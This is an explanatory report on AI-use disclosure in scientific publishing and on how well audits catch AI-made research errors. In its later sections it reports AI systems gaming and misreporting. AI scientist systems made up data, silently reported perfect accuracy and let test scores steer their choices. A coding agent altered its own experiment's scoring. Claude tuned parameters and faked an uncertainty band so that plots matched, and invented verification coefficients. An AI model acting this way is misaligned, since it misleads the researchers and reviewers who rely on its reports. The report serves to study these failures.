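The largest count comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026). He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly cited journals and estimated how much AI-generated text there was in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70 per cent of the journals had a policy. Nearly all of these (3,556) allowed AI but required authors to disclose it, while 27 banned it and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

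The policies made no measurable difference to how fast AI text spread. He and Bu also searched the full text of 164,579 papers for statements disclosing AI help with the writing. Among the 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023, they found 76 such statements, or about one in a thousand. The rate rose to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

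He and Bu estimated AI use from word frequencies. Language models use some adjectives, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", more often than scientists did before ChatGPT. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 10 of every 1,000 abstracts written by people and 60 of every 1,000 written by AI models. If it appears in 20 of every 1,000 abstracts in a group of journals, a mixture of four-fifths human and one-fifth AI abstracts would explain the figure, because (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 60) = 20. He and Bu compared all the adjectives at once in this way and chose the mixture that fitted best. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

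This method estimates AI use across groups of papers and cannot identify which individual papers involved AI. It can also overestimate AI use in fields with formulaic prose or among authors writing in a second language. It cannot distinguish a model that corrected the grammar from one that wrote the discussion section. It would also miss a model that analysed the data but wrote none of the text, because the adjectives it counts would not change.

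The ratio of 40 to 1 is also less precise than it looks. He and Bu had the full text of only 4,513 papers from 2025, so a rate of 0.43 per cent represents at most about 19 disclosures. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any made in cover letters to journals. They also left out disclosures of AI use for anything other than writing. These problems could change the ratio a good deal, but probably not enough to close the gap.

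Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures were in journals with AI policies. About 70 per cent of all the journals had a policy, so authors in those journals do not seem to have been much more likely to disclose. A few dozen papers are too few to settle the question, and some policies may have been too recent to affect papers already in preparation.

Journals get more disclosures when they ask every author about AI use. The BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began doing so in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals and found that 5.7 per cent disclosed AI use. In their conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, 87 per cent of the 1,431 manuscripts with a disclosure reported help with the quality of the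 writing. Only 44 reported that AI had collected or analysed data, which is fewer than two in every thousand submissions.

In surveys, by contrast, 50 to 76 per cent of researchers say they use AI in their research. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, since someone who used a chatbot for one project last year would answer yes to the survey but could truthfully tell a journal that AI had no part in a different manuscript. AlFayyad and colleagues nevertheless suspect under-reporting.

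The rate was even lower at the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, where Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found disclosures in 2.7 per cent of 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025 (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). A later count, to October 2025, put the rate at 3.3 per cent overall and 5.97 per cent by the end of the period, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). Perlis, an editor at the network, said that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that editors have to trust authors to be honest.

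Software that analyses individual papers also suggests that many authors don't disclose their use of AI, though the software makes mistakes. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles from one journal, *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195 of them as probably more than 10 per cent AI-generated, and only six of those disclosed help from a language model. Only 15 articles in the whole set disclosed such help, and the detector missed nine of them, perhaps because their authors had used AI lightly. It may therefore have missed many other articles whose authors used AI. The 195 also probably include a few false alarms, since the detector flagged some articles from before ChatGPT.

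The journals of the American Association for Cancer Research required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted a manuscript. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found likely AI text in 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024. The detector had flagged only 0.22 per cent of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms can explain very little of the 2024 figure. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reported that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI.

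### What authors disclose when most of them do

Disclosure is much more common in computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI statements in 64 per cent of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, 40 per cent of the 3,216 accepted papers had one.

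Most of these statements concern the uses that readers care least about. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it was to disclose AI's help with each of 21 research tasks. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability scored below 2.5, near the bottom. Yet 96.5 per cent of the ICLR statements mentioned editing, 16.1 per cent code and 2.1 per cent synthetic data. We cannot tell from the statements whether authors use AI more for editing than for anything else or leave out the more serious uses.

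Some of the statements reveal little about the papers that contain them. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. According to the statement, AI was used only to improve the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. A detector classified the statement itself as AI-generated. It could still be true of some of the 95 papers, but an editor could not use it to choose which to check.

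For its 2027 conference, ICLR made a section on AI use compulsory. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read these sections in 160 randomly chosen submissions. None of the authors claimed to have used no AI. One paper mentioned AI only as part of the method it studied, and the researchers sorted the other 159 by the most substantial use they reported:

- 61 used AI for writing, literature searches, formatting or figures;
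- 37 also used it for code;
- 37 took ideas, analysis or interpretation from it and acted on them;
- 24 had AI do some of the research largely on its own, such as running experiments.

More than 60 per cent reported using AI for something beyond help with the text. That is a large change from the previous year's conference, but the compulsory section may not be the only cause. AI models had also improved in the meantime, and the two research teams sorted the statements differently.

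The table shows how widely disclosure varies with the field and with how the question is put.

| Papers | Period or event | Share disclosing AI use | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full texts from highly cited journals | January to March 2025 | 0.43% | He and Bu |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | Perlis and colleagues |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
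| Papers accepted by EMNLP | 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Submissions to ICLR | 2026 | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Sample of 160 submissions to ICLR | 2027 | 99% | Leysen and colleagues |

When nearly every paper discloses AI use, disclosure alone no longer singles any of them out. Editors have to rely on what the statement describes, and authors choose its wording. Leysen and colleagues note that most authors wrote that AI "assisted" or "helped", which fits any share of the work. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean that a model corrected the grammar or that it did part of the research. Leysen and colleagues put vague statements at the lowest level consistent with the wording, so their count of 24 papers in the last group is probably too low.

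### Why authors keep quiet

Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits and translates academic papers, has trained thousands of researchers in using AI and often asks them whether they disclose it. He writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that fear is the main reason they don't. Several people can reject a manuscript, and one of them may dislike AI. If there are four such people and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of holding a disclosure against the authors, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

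Other researchers told Staiman that they did not know what counts as AI use. One early-career researcher does not report using AI for tasks he could have done himself. Others are unaware that their word processor or search engine uses AI. Staiman's company also gets more and more requests to remove signs of AI from manuscripts. These are anecdotes from someone who sells services to authors, but they fit the low rates of disclosure at journals that require it.

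*AI Disclosure Without Protection* compares publishing organisations' policies and finds detailed duties for authors but almost no guidance for reviewers on how to interpret a disclosure. A reviewer who reads that a model wrote the analysis code is therefore free to test the code, mark the paper down without testing it, or ignore the disclosure. Only Wiley states directly that disclosed use of AI in developing a manuscript is not a reason to reject it. None of the organisations has an appeal procedure for authors who think a disclosure counted against them.

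He and Bu describe authors' reluctance as a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, disagrees. "I would describe it as a lie," he said in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, and compared it with hiding a conflict of interest. His description fits an author who answers "no" to a journal's direct question, but it is harder to apply to someone who misread a vague rule about light editing. Glynn wants publishers to clarify such rules.

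### Whether a disclosure lowers a paper's rating

Authors have some reason to worry about disclosing AI use. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI, because they saw the work as less legitimate. This happened whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved. But the experiments were about trust in people and organisations in general, and none had participants review a scientific paper.

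Disclosing AI use can have only a small effect on how readers rate a piece of writing. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written health news article. Some copies included a statement that AI tools had assisted with it. Readers rated those copies lower on qualities such as trustworthiness and writing, but by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether their copy included the statement, which may have diluted the effect.

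With scientific abstracts, the result went the other way. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) had 69 people with some background in machine learning or statistics rate abstracts written by a person, written by a model from the rest of the paper, or written by a person and edited by a model. Half the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table gives the average trust rating, on a scale from −2 to 2.

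| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the source of an abstract had more trust in the two kinds written by a person than readers who didn't, and about the same trust in the third kind. With so few readers, some of this could be chance. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether each average differed from zero, which doesn't show whether the two groups differed from each other.

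The two experiments also made different comparisons. Cheong and colleagues compared readers who saw a disclosure with readers who had no particular reason to think about AI. Akpinar and colleagues asked readers who weren't told the source to judge whether a model had written the text. Those readers guessed no better than chance and suspected AI everywhere, even in abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. Disclosure may therefore harm an author when readers assume that people write papers, but do little or no harm when readers already suspect everyone of using AI.

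Leysen and colleagues used complete scientific papers, unlike the previous two experiments, but their reviewers were AI models, which some conferences now use alongside people. They took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the statement on AI use. The statements ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. The levels in between were help with writing, code and research, and then an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments. Six AI models produced 23,652 reviews.

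Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. All six reviewers gave lower ratings on average when the disclosure statement attributed the entire paper to AI. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it attributed the experiments to an AI agent, even with a note that the authors had reviewed each step. The science in the paper was the same each time, so these reviewers were reacting to the disclosure.

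To estimate how such a penalty might affect acceptance, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4 per cent of papers on one AI reviewer's rating. Every paper initially carried a statement that its authors had used no AI. The researchers then took one accepted paper at a time, switched it to the agent statement and used a new review. Because the AI reviewers were inconsistent, some papers would have been rejected on a second review even without the switch, so the researchers subtracted that share. Where the penalty was significant, the agent statement led to the rejection of a further 8 to 18 of every 100 accepted papers. Real conferences use several reviewers and a human decision-maker, which would probably reduce the effect.

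Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The closest evidence is a study they cite of real peer review, in which reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers with detectable AI text, but not to strong papers with it. Those reviewers were reacting to the text itself, so the study does not isolate the effect of disclosure.

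Authors' names affect how human reviewers judge a paper. In an experiment that *PNAS* published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Reviewers saw the same manuscript with the laureate's name, the junior researcher's name or no name. With the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent with no name and 65 per cent with the junior researcher's name.

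A famous author could probably disclose heavy AI use at less risk than an unknown one. Staiman similarly argues that authors with the least influence have the strongest incentive not to tell editors. If he is right, the disclosures editors receive will not be a fair sample of AI-assisted work.

### Whether anyone checks more closely

A lower rating does not mean that a paper was examined more closely. A reviewer can mark a paper down for using AI without opening its code, while another who checks every line, and would have found any error, can still rate it favourably. None of the experiments on scientific texts described above counted the errors readers found.

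Akpinar and colleagues come closest to answering this, because they also analysed their readers' written comments. Readers who did not know the source often looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing or a lack of personal pronouns. Those who knew the source more often complained that an abstract gave no numbers to support its conclusions. This suggests that disclosure can free readers to concentrate on the evidence. But the readers saw only abstracts, which gave them little evidence to examine, and a language model sorted their comments into themes under one researcher's supervision.

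*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) measured how much researchers edited abstracts written by human experts or language models. Some of the researchers were told the source. Those who knew that a model had written an abstract edited it more than those who did not. Other experts then voted to accept or reject the edited abstracts without knowing the original source, and the source made no difference to their votes. Disclosure changed how much work the researchers put into AI-written text, but they were acting as authors and had to submit their own versions for review. This gave them a reason to improve the text that a reviewer does not have.

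Journal records suggest that disclosure may even lead to less review. In the later JAMA Network count, disclosure of AI use was more common in manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review than in those accepted or sent back for revision. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with detected AI text were also rejected before peer review at a substantially higher rate. When an editor rejects a manuscript at that stage, no reviewer examines its data or methods. The authors can then send it to another journal, with or without the disclosure.

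These are correlations. Authors who rely on AI may submit weaker papers, and editors may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to AI. In the cancer journals, the pattern held whether or not the authors worked in an English-speaking country, so language alone does not explain it.

If editors started giving disclosed papers an extra check, they would mostly be checking papers where AI use is unlikely to affect whether the results are right. Of the 1,431 BMJ manuscripts that disclosed AI use, only 3 per cent reported using it to collect or analyse data, and most of the rest reported using it for help with writing. At the JAMA Network, authors from countries where English is not an official language were more likely to disclose AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that disclosing a translation could expose such authors to prejudice, and suggest hiding disclosures about language help from reviewers.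 Reviewers would still see the disclosures that matter more for checking the research.

### What an extra check on disclosed papers would catch

He and Bu's figures for early 2025 can be used to estimate how much journals could gain from checking papers that disclose AI use more carefully. Of 10,000 papers, 43 (0.43 per cent) would disclose AI use, and forty times as many, or 1,720, would show signs of it. Suppose that every paper with a disclosure, and no other, gets an extra check that catches 80 per cent of faulty papers.

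If one in ten of the 1,720 AI-assisted papers has a serious fault, 172 are faulty. About 4.3 of those are among the 43 papers that disclosed AI use, and the extra check catches 80 per cent of them, or about 3.4. That is 2 per cent of all the faulty papers. This share (0.8 × 43 ÷ 1,720) does not depend on the fault rate, because the same rate applies to papers that disclosed AI use and papers that didn't.

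The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The statistical estimate of 1,720 is right, and the 43 papers are among them.
- Papers that disclose AI use are as likely to be faulty as those that do not.
- Everyone who discloses gets the check, and the prospect of it does not change who discloses.
- The usual peer review treats all the papers alike.

The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Authors who disclose may be more careful than average. If their papers were half as likely to be faulty, the extra check would catch about 1 per cent of the faulty AI-assisted papers. Or they may disclose because they relied on AI more heavily. If that made their papers twice as likely to be faulty, the check would catch about 4 per cent. The third assumption is probably too generous, because a check that falls only on those who disclose gives authors another reason not to.

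The table compares this with other ways of choosing papers, on the same assumptions.

| Papers that get the extra check | Number checked | Faulty AI-assisted papers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Those that disclose AI use | 43 | 2% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 43 | 0.3% |
| Those that disclose, if a quarter of AI-assisted papers did | 430 | 20% |
| 1,720 chosen at random | 1,720 | 14% |
| All papers | 10,000 | 80% |

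Disclosure helps editors choose which papers to check. An editor who checks the 43 disclosed papers catches about six times as many faulty AI-assisted papers as one who checks 43 at random. But so few papers disclose AI use that the benefit is limited. Editors can't check the 1,720 AI-assisted papers directly, because He and Bu's method estimates how many there are without identifying them.

If almost all of the 10,000 papers disclosed AI use under a compulsory statement like ICLR's, checking every disclosed paper would take nearly as much work as checking them all. An editor might instead check only the papers in which an AI agent had done some of the research. In Leysen and colleagues' sample, that was 24 of 160 papers, or 15 per cent, which would be 1,500 of the 10,000. This would work better than checking papers in which a model had corrected the English, provided that authors described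 agents' work as plainly as other uses, but some AI reviewers already penalise authors for doing so.

### A physics paper and its author's announcement

In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a peer-reviewed paper in *Physics Letters B* on whether nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. He then stated publicly that its main idea had come from OpenAI's GPT-5. After that, Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, published a criticism of the paper, and Hsu replied.

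The order of events suggests that crediting the AI attracted scrutiny that peer review had not provided. But Oppenheim works on closely related questions and might have read the paper anyway. Hsu's statement was also unusual. It is news when a physicist announces that an AI supplied the main idea of a published paper, and this gives specialists a reason to look at a paper they might otherwise have missed. A disclosure in the acknowledgements reaches only people who are already reading the paper, and it is usually about using a model to improve the English.

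## Which checks find the errors AI makes in research?

Jonathan Oppenheim could dispute the idea behind Stephen Hsu's paper because he could read it in the paper. Many of the errors that AI makes in research aren't visible in the text, so a referee who reads every line can still miss them, whether or not the authors disclosed that they used AI.

### Four faults and an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four methodological flaws. Both systems can do machine learning research without human help.

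The researchers invented the problem, because the language models inside the systems might have been trained on any existing one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI scientist system has to develop a program that learns from labelled rows to predict the labels of new ones. The data are split into training, validation and test sets, as is usual in machine learning. The program learns from the training data, and researchers use the validation data to compare versions of it. They should use the test data only once, to measure how well the final version works.

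AI systems may choose easy benchmarks, the data sets on which researchers compare methods. Luo and colleagues offered each AI system 20 data sets, graded by difficulty, and asked it to choose four without telling it the grades. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each data set, 47 per cent of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when it could not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data sets, and in 82 per cent of its runs it took the first four on the list.

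The researchers tested whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory trained their programs on the test data. They flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random, so a program that hadn't been trained on the test data could not be expected to score above 80 or 70 per cent, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and 3 of those runs reported 100 per cent accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of 20 runs, and neither resulting paper mentioned it.

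The researchers also supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one would give better results than the other. They found no sign that either system favoured the measure with better results. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with its own measure.

Both systems did let test scores influence which experiments they chose. Each runs many versions of an experiment and rates them to decide which to develop and report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on all three parts of the data, and then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. Instead, the AI Scientist v2 went from picking the best candidate in 82 per cent of trials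 to 31.5 per cent, and from never picking the worst to picking it in 49 per cent. Agent Laboratory changed less, from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent for the best candidate and from 1 to 10 per cent for the worst.

### Why the paper still looks sound

A system might try 20 versions of a program, each of which would classify 70 per cent of all possible rows correctly. On a test set of 1,000 rows, their scores would vary by chance around 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 72.7 per cent. The system might then write up the top-scoring version and report that it beat the previous best of 70 per cent on data it had never trained on.

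Every statement in that paper is true. Anyone who reruns the winning program on the same test set will get 72.7 per cent again, but on a new test set it would score about 70. The paper leaves out the 19 other versions, so readers can't see the problem. The hospital researchers would mislead readers in the same way by not reporting their first run, though an AI scientist system can produce many more runs to choose from.

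Luo and colleagues then had another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit projects for the four faults, using written rules for recognising each one. For each fault it judged 200 projects, half of them faulty. It received either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the trace logs, the step-by-step records of what the system did. It was right 51 per cent of the time from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74 per cent of the time with the logs and code.

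The table shows the true positive rate, which is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

| Fault | Paper alone: true / false positives | With logs and code: true / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
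| Reporting only the best test result | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| All four | 47.0% / 44.3% | 78.3% / 30.0% |

Logs and code made the largest difference in detecting training on test data. That fault lies in how a program splits the data, which an auditor can see in the code. Selective reporting was the hardest fault to catch in both conditions.

In a set of 100 papers, of which 20 have one of these faults, the auditor would flag about 9 of the 20 faulty papers and 35 of the 80 sound ones from the papers alone. An editor who followed up every flag would find a fault in about one in five, the same rate as picking papers at random. With logs and code, the auditor would flag about 16 faulty papers and 24 sound ones. Two in five flags would be right, and about 4 faulty papers would go unflagged instead of 11.

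That is an improvement, but 24 false accusations in 100 papers would create a lot of work for editors and authors. The rates also apply to one fault at a time. If the auditor checked every paper for all four faults, and its mistakes were independent, about 77 per cent of sound papers would get at least one false alarm, even with access to the logs and code. Editors could use such an audit to decide where to look first, but not to justify rejecting a paper.

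### Newer systems and better auditors

Luo and colleagues did not test human referees, who might do better than Gemini at finding faults from the paper alone. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, and planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. An AI system that kept a misleading log would be even harder to audit.

The two systems and the auditor date from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Even in 2025, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues objected in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that the study covered only early systems without modern coding agents. Their own system used such an agent, Claude Code, and an AI reviewer gave its papers higher scores than those of earlier systems. They still list detecting fabricated descriptions as an unsolved problem. Better models can also still improve a score by the wrong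 means. Lange and colleagues found in 2026 that a coding agent had changed the scoring of its own experiment.

The closest later test, though not a replication, is reported in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026). Researchers inserted errors into the claims of several AI research systems and gave newer models the systems' records to audit. The auditors did worse with the records of two rival systems than with DiscoveryAgent's, which link each claim to its evidence. One of the rivals left an unstructured folder of logs, code, data and figures. Even auditors based on a strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, missed errors when the evidence in the record was scattered across separate experiments. The developers were testing their own product, so the size of its advantage needs independent confirmation. The strong auditors' failures are more informative because they suggest that a journal that only required authors to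 upload their logs would benefit less than Luo and colleagues' figures imply.

Another developer's test had a similar result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, checked whether claims matched the sources, code or experiments behind them. They found mismatch rates of 3.6 to 16.7 per cent in their own system, which was designed to prevent mismatches, and higher rates in the three systems they compared it with.

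AI auditors still raise false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 cases in which an AI auditor had flagged code that passed its tests. The researchers ran the code on the inputs suggested in the flags. The code's answer differed from the reference solution's in two cases and matched it every time in nine. The other nine flags contained no usable input, so nobody could confirm or refute them. Someone who understands the code has to sort through such flags.

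### What Schwartz found by checking every step

Matthew Schwartz's account of supervising Claude Opus 4.5, published in March 2026, shows what an expert can find with full access to the work. Under Schwartz's rules, Claude had to do everything itself in response to written prompts, and Schwartz could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. Claude split the project into 102 tasks and summarised each one, which left a record to check the draft against. Within days, Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with plots that agreed with simulations.

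When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. The table lists the main faults he describes. The last column covers the case of a referee who had only the draft.

| What Claude did | How it came to light | Could a referee have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted parameters until plots matched | Schwartz questioned a logarithm that seemed wrong | The odd logarithm, but not the adjustments |
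| Dropped a component of the uncertainty band and smoothed the curve | The plot looked too good | No, unless the text described it |
| Built the paper on a formula from a different physical system | Schwartz spent hours checking it | Yes, with hours of specialist work |
| Asserted how low-energy radiation affects the result, and got it wrong | Schwartz asked for a derivation from scratch | Yes, since the draft gave no derivation |
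| Invented coefficients in documents meant to verify the formulas | Schwartz compared them with the paper | No, they were separate documents |
| Oversimplified a formula when turning it into code | Hours of debugging | Not without the code |
| Mishandled a standard subtraction and missed some terms | Schwartz's own check, after three AI models had missed it | Yes, by redoing the calculation |
| Left in repetitions, forgotten sections and inconsistent notation | Schwartz read the draft section by section | Yes |

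A referee would easily have noticed the untidy writing, but it was the least important problem. The most serious error was in the central formula, since everything later in the paper followed from it. The formula was in plain view but looked natural, and even Schwartz did not spot the error at first. Once he knew what was wrong, Claude needed only a two-sentence prompt to derive the missing piece and correct the formula.

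The doctored uncertainty band was a different kind of error. Schwartz had asked for the standard method, in which the physicist varies three ingredients of the calculation and plots how far the answer moves, but Claude varied only two. If the draft had described the standard method, a referee would have had no reason to doubt the plot, however long they studied it. The faked plot looks much like the final one, which Schwartz confirmed after many checks. The plotting code, however, would have shown that an ingredient was missing.

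Schwartz also had Claude run tests that are routine in the field, such as checking that the new formula agrees with simpler known results where it should, and each one exposed more errors. Claude did not know which tests to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude could do it in about five minutes, while a student might need two weeks. A demanding referee could also ask for these tests, but the author would have to report the results honestly.

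Schwartz also used AI models to check one another. Claude wrote out every calculation in detail, and GPT and Gemini looked for mistakes. This worked well enough that he treated agreement among all three as a good sign. GPT also solved the hardest integral. But in a few places all three missed the same terms, and none of them handled a standard subtraction correctly, which left a stray log(4π) in the result. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same physics literature, so they can have the same gaps and habits.

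The finished paper shows little of this. In the acknowledgement, Schwartz writes that he conceived and directed the project, guided "the AI assistants" and validated the calculations. He credits Claude with the calculations and the manuscript, as the abstract does, and also mentions the simulations, the figures and the use of Claude Code. At the end, he takes full responsibility for the paper's content and integrity.

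This is a much fuller disclosure than most authors give, but it would not help a referee decide where to look because it does not mention the formula that was wrong or the plot that Claude faked. It is also not quite accurate about credit, since it lists among Claude's calculations the one whose integral GPT solved, according to Schwartz's own account, and does not name GPT or Gemini.

Schwartz could do this checking because he had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months without AI. With Claude it took two weeks, and he spent much of that time checking. An author who could not have done the calculation would have had the same polished draft after three days, along with Claude's assurance that it was correct. This evidence comes from one project with one model, and nobody has independently searched the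 final paper for errors that Schwartz missed.

### References to works that do not exist

Hallucinated references are much easier to find, because software can check whether a cited work exists by looking it up in a database, without understanding the paper. Researchers have therefore counted them on a scale that nobody has attempted for faults like those in Schwartz's draft.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some real references fail to match a database because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen since before language models came into wide use. Projecting from data up to August, they estimated that papers from 2025 in the four collections would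 contain 146,932 hallucinated references. The estimated rate in August ranged from 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, a biology server, to 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

In a study published in *The Lancet*, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of 97.1 million references it could verify, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

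Both audits found that fabricated references are increasing fast, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. Topaz's team found about 4 in every 100,000 references over the whole period, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 270 in every 100,000 in PubMed Central for August 2025. The steep rise since 2023 is not enough to explain this gap, but the teams also used different methods. Topaz's team counted only references that its software individually identified as fabricated, with 91 per cent precision, so it may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues counted any increase in unmatched references, whatever the cause, but they consider their total a lower bound because they looked only for titles that don't exist.

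Counts in computer science show the same growth. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Most dated from 2025, and half came from a single conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a smaller, hand-checked count in computing education. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. The researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references across all the publications they examined, so even this simple check needs a person to verify the results.

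The best-known count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers and listed 100 hallucinated references in 51 or 53 of them (the company gives both numbers), about 1 per cent of the total. Some references gave their authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) points out that three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers, and that reviewers do not systematically check whether references exist.

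An untraceable reference does not prove that the authors used AI. *GhostCite* (2026) describes one in a paper from a 2022 security conference, held before the release of ChatGPT. The link to AI is clearer across whole fields. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in the fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing.

Existing checks let most hallucinated references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

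### Whether easy checks crowd out hard ones

A reference checker would have found none of the faults in Schwartz's table and none of the four that Luo and colleagues looked for. If editors focus on what software can count, they could end up publishing papers with accurate references and unreliable results. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a debate among computer scientists over whether conferences should retract a paper with one hallucinated reference or let its authors correct it. They couldn't have the same debate about papers that report only their best test score, because nobody knows which papers those are.

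None of these audits measured whether reviewers who look for false references spend less time on methods. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though the moderators do not systematically audit references. An invented reference may therefore be a sign of wider carelessness and a sensible reason to check the rest of the paper more closely.

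Fabricated references are only a weak sign of faults elsewhere in a paper, though. Retraction Watch reports that about 91 per cent of the papers Topaz's team flagged had only one or two, and Topaz thinks correction may suit such papers better than retraction when the references are incidental. The sign will also weaken as more people use it. An author can run the same software before submitting, delete the false references and leave a faulty analysis untouched, so editors would see a clean list from careful and careless authors alike.

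Even when every reference is real, the references may not support the text. Zhao and colleagues consider it more common for authors to cite real works for claims those works do not make, and no software can yet detect this reliably. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* similarly notes that GPTZero's count does not show whether the papers have errors in their content. Finding those errors would take proper fact-checking.

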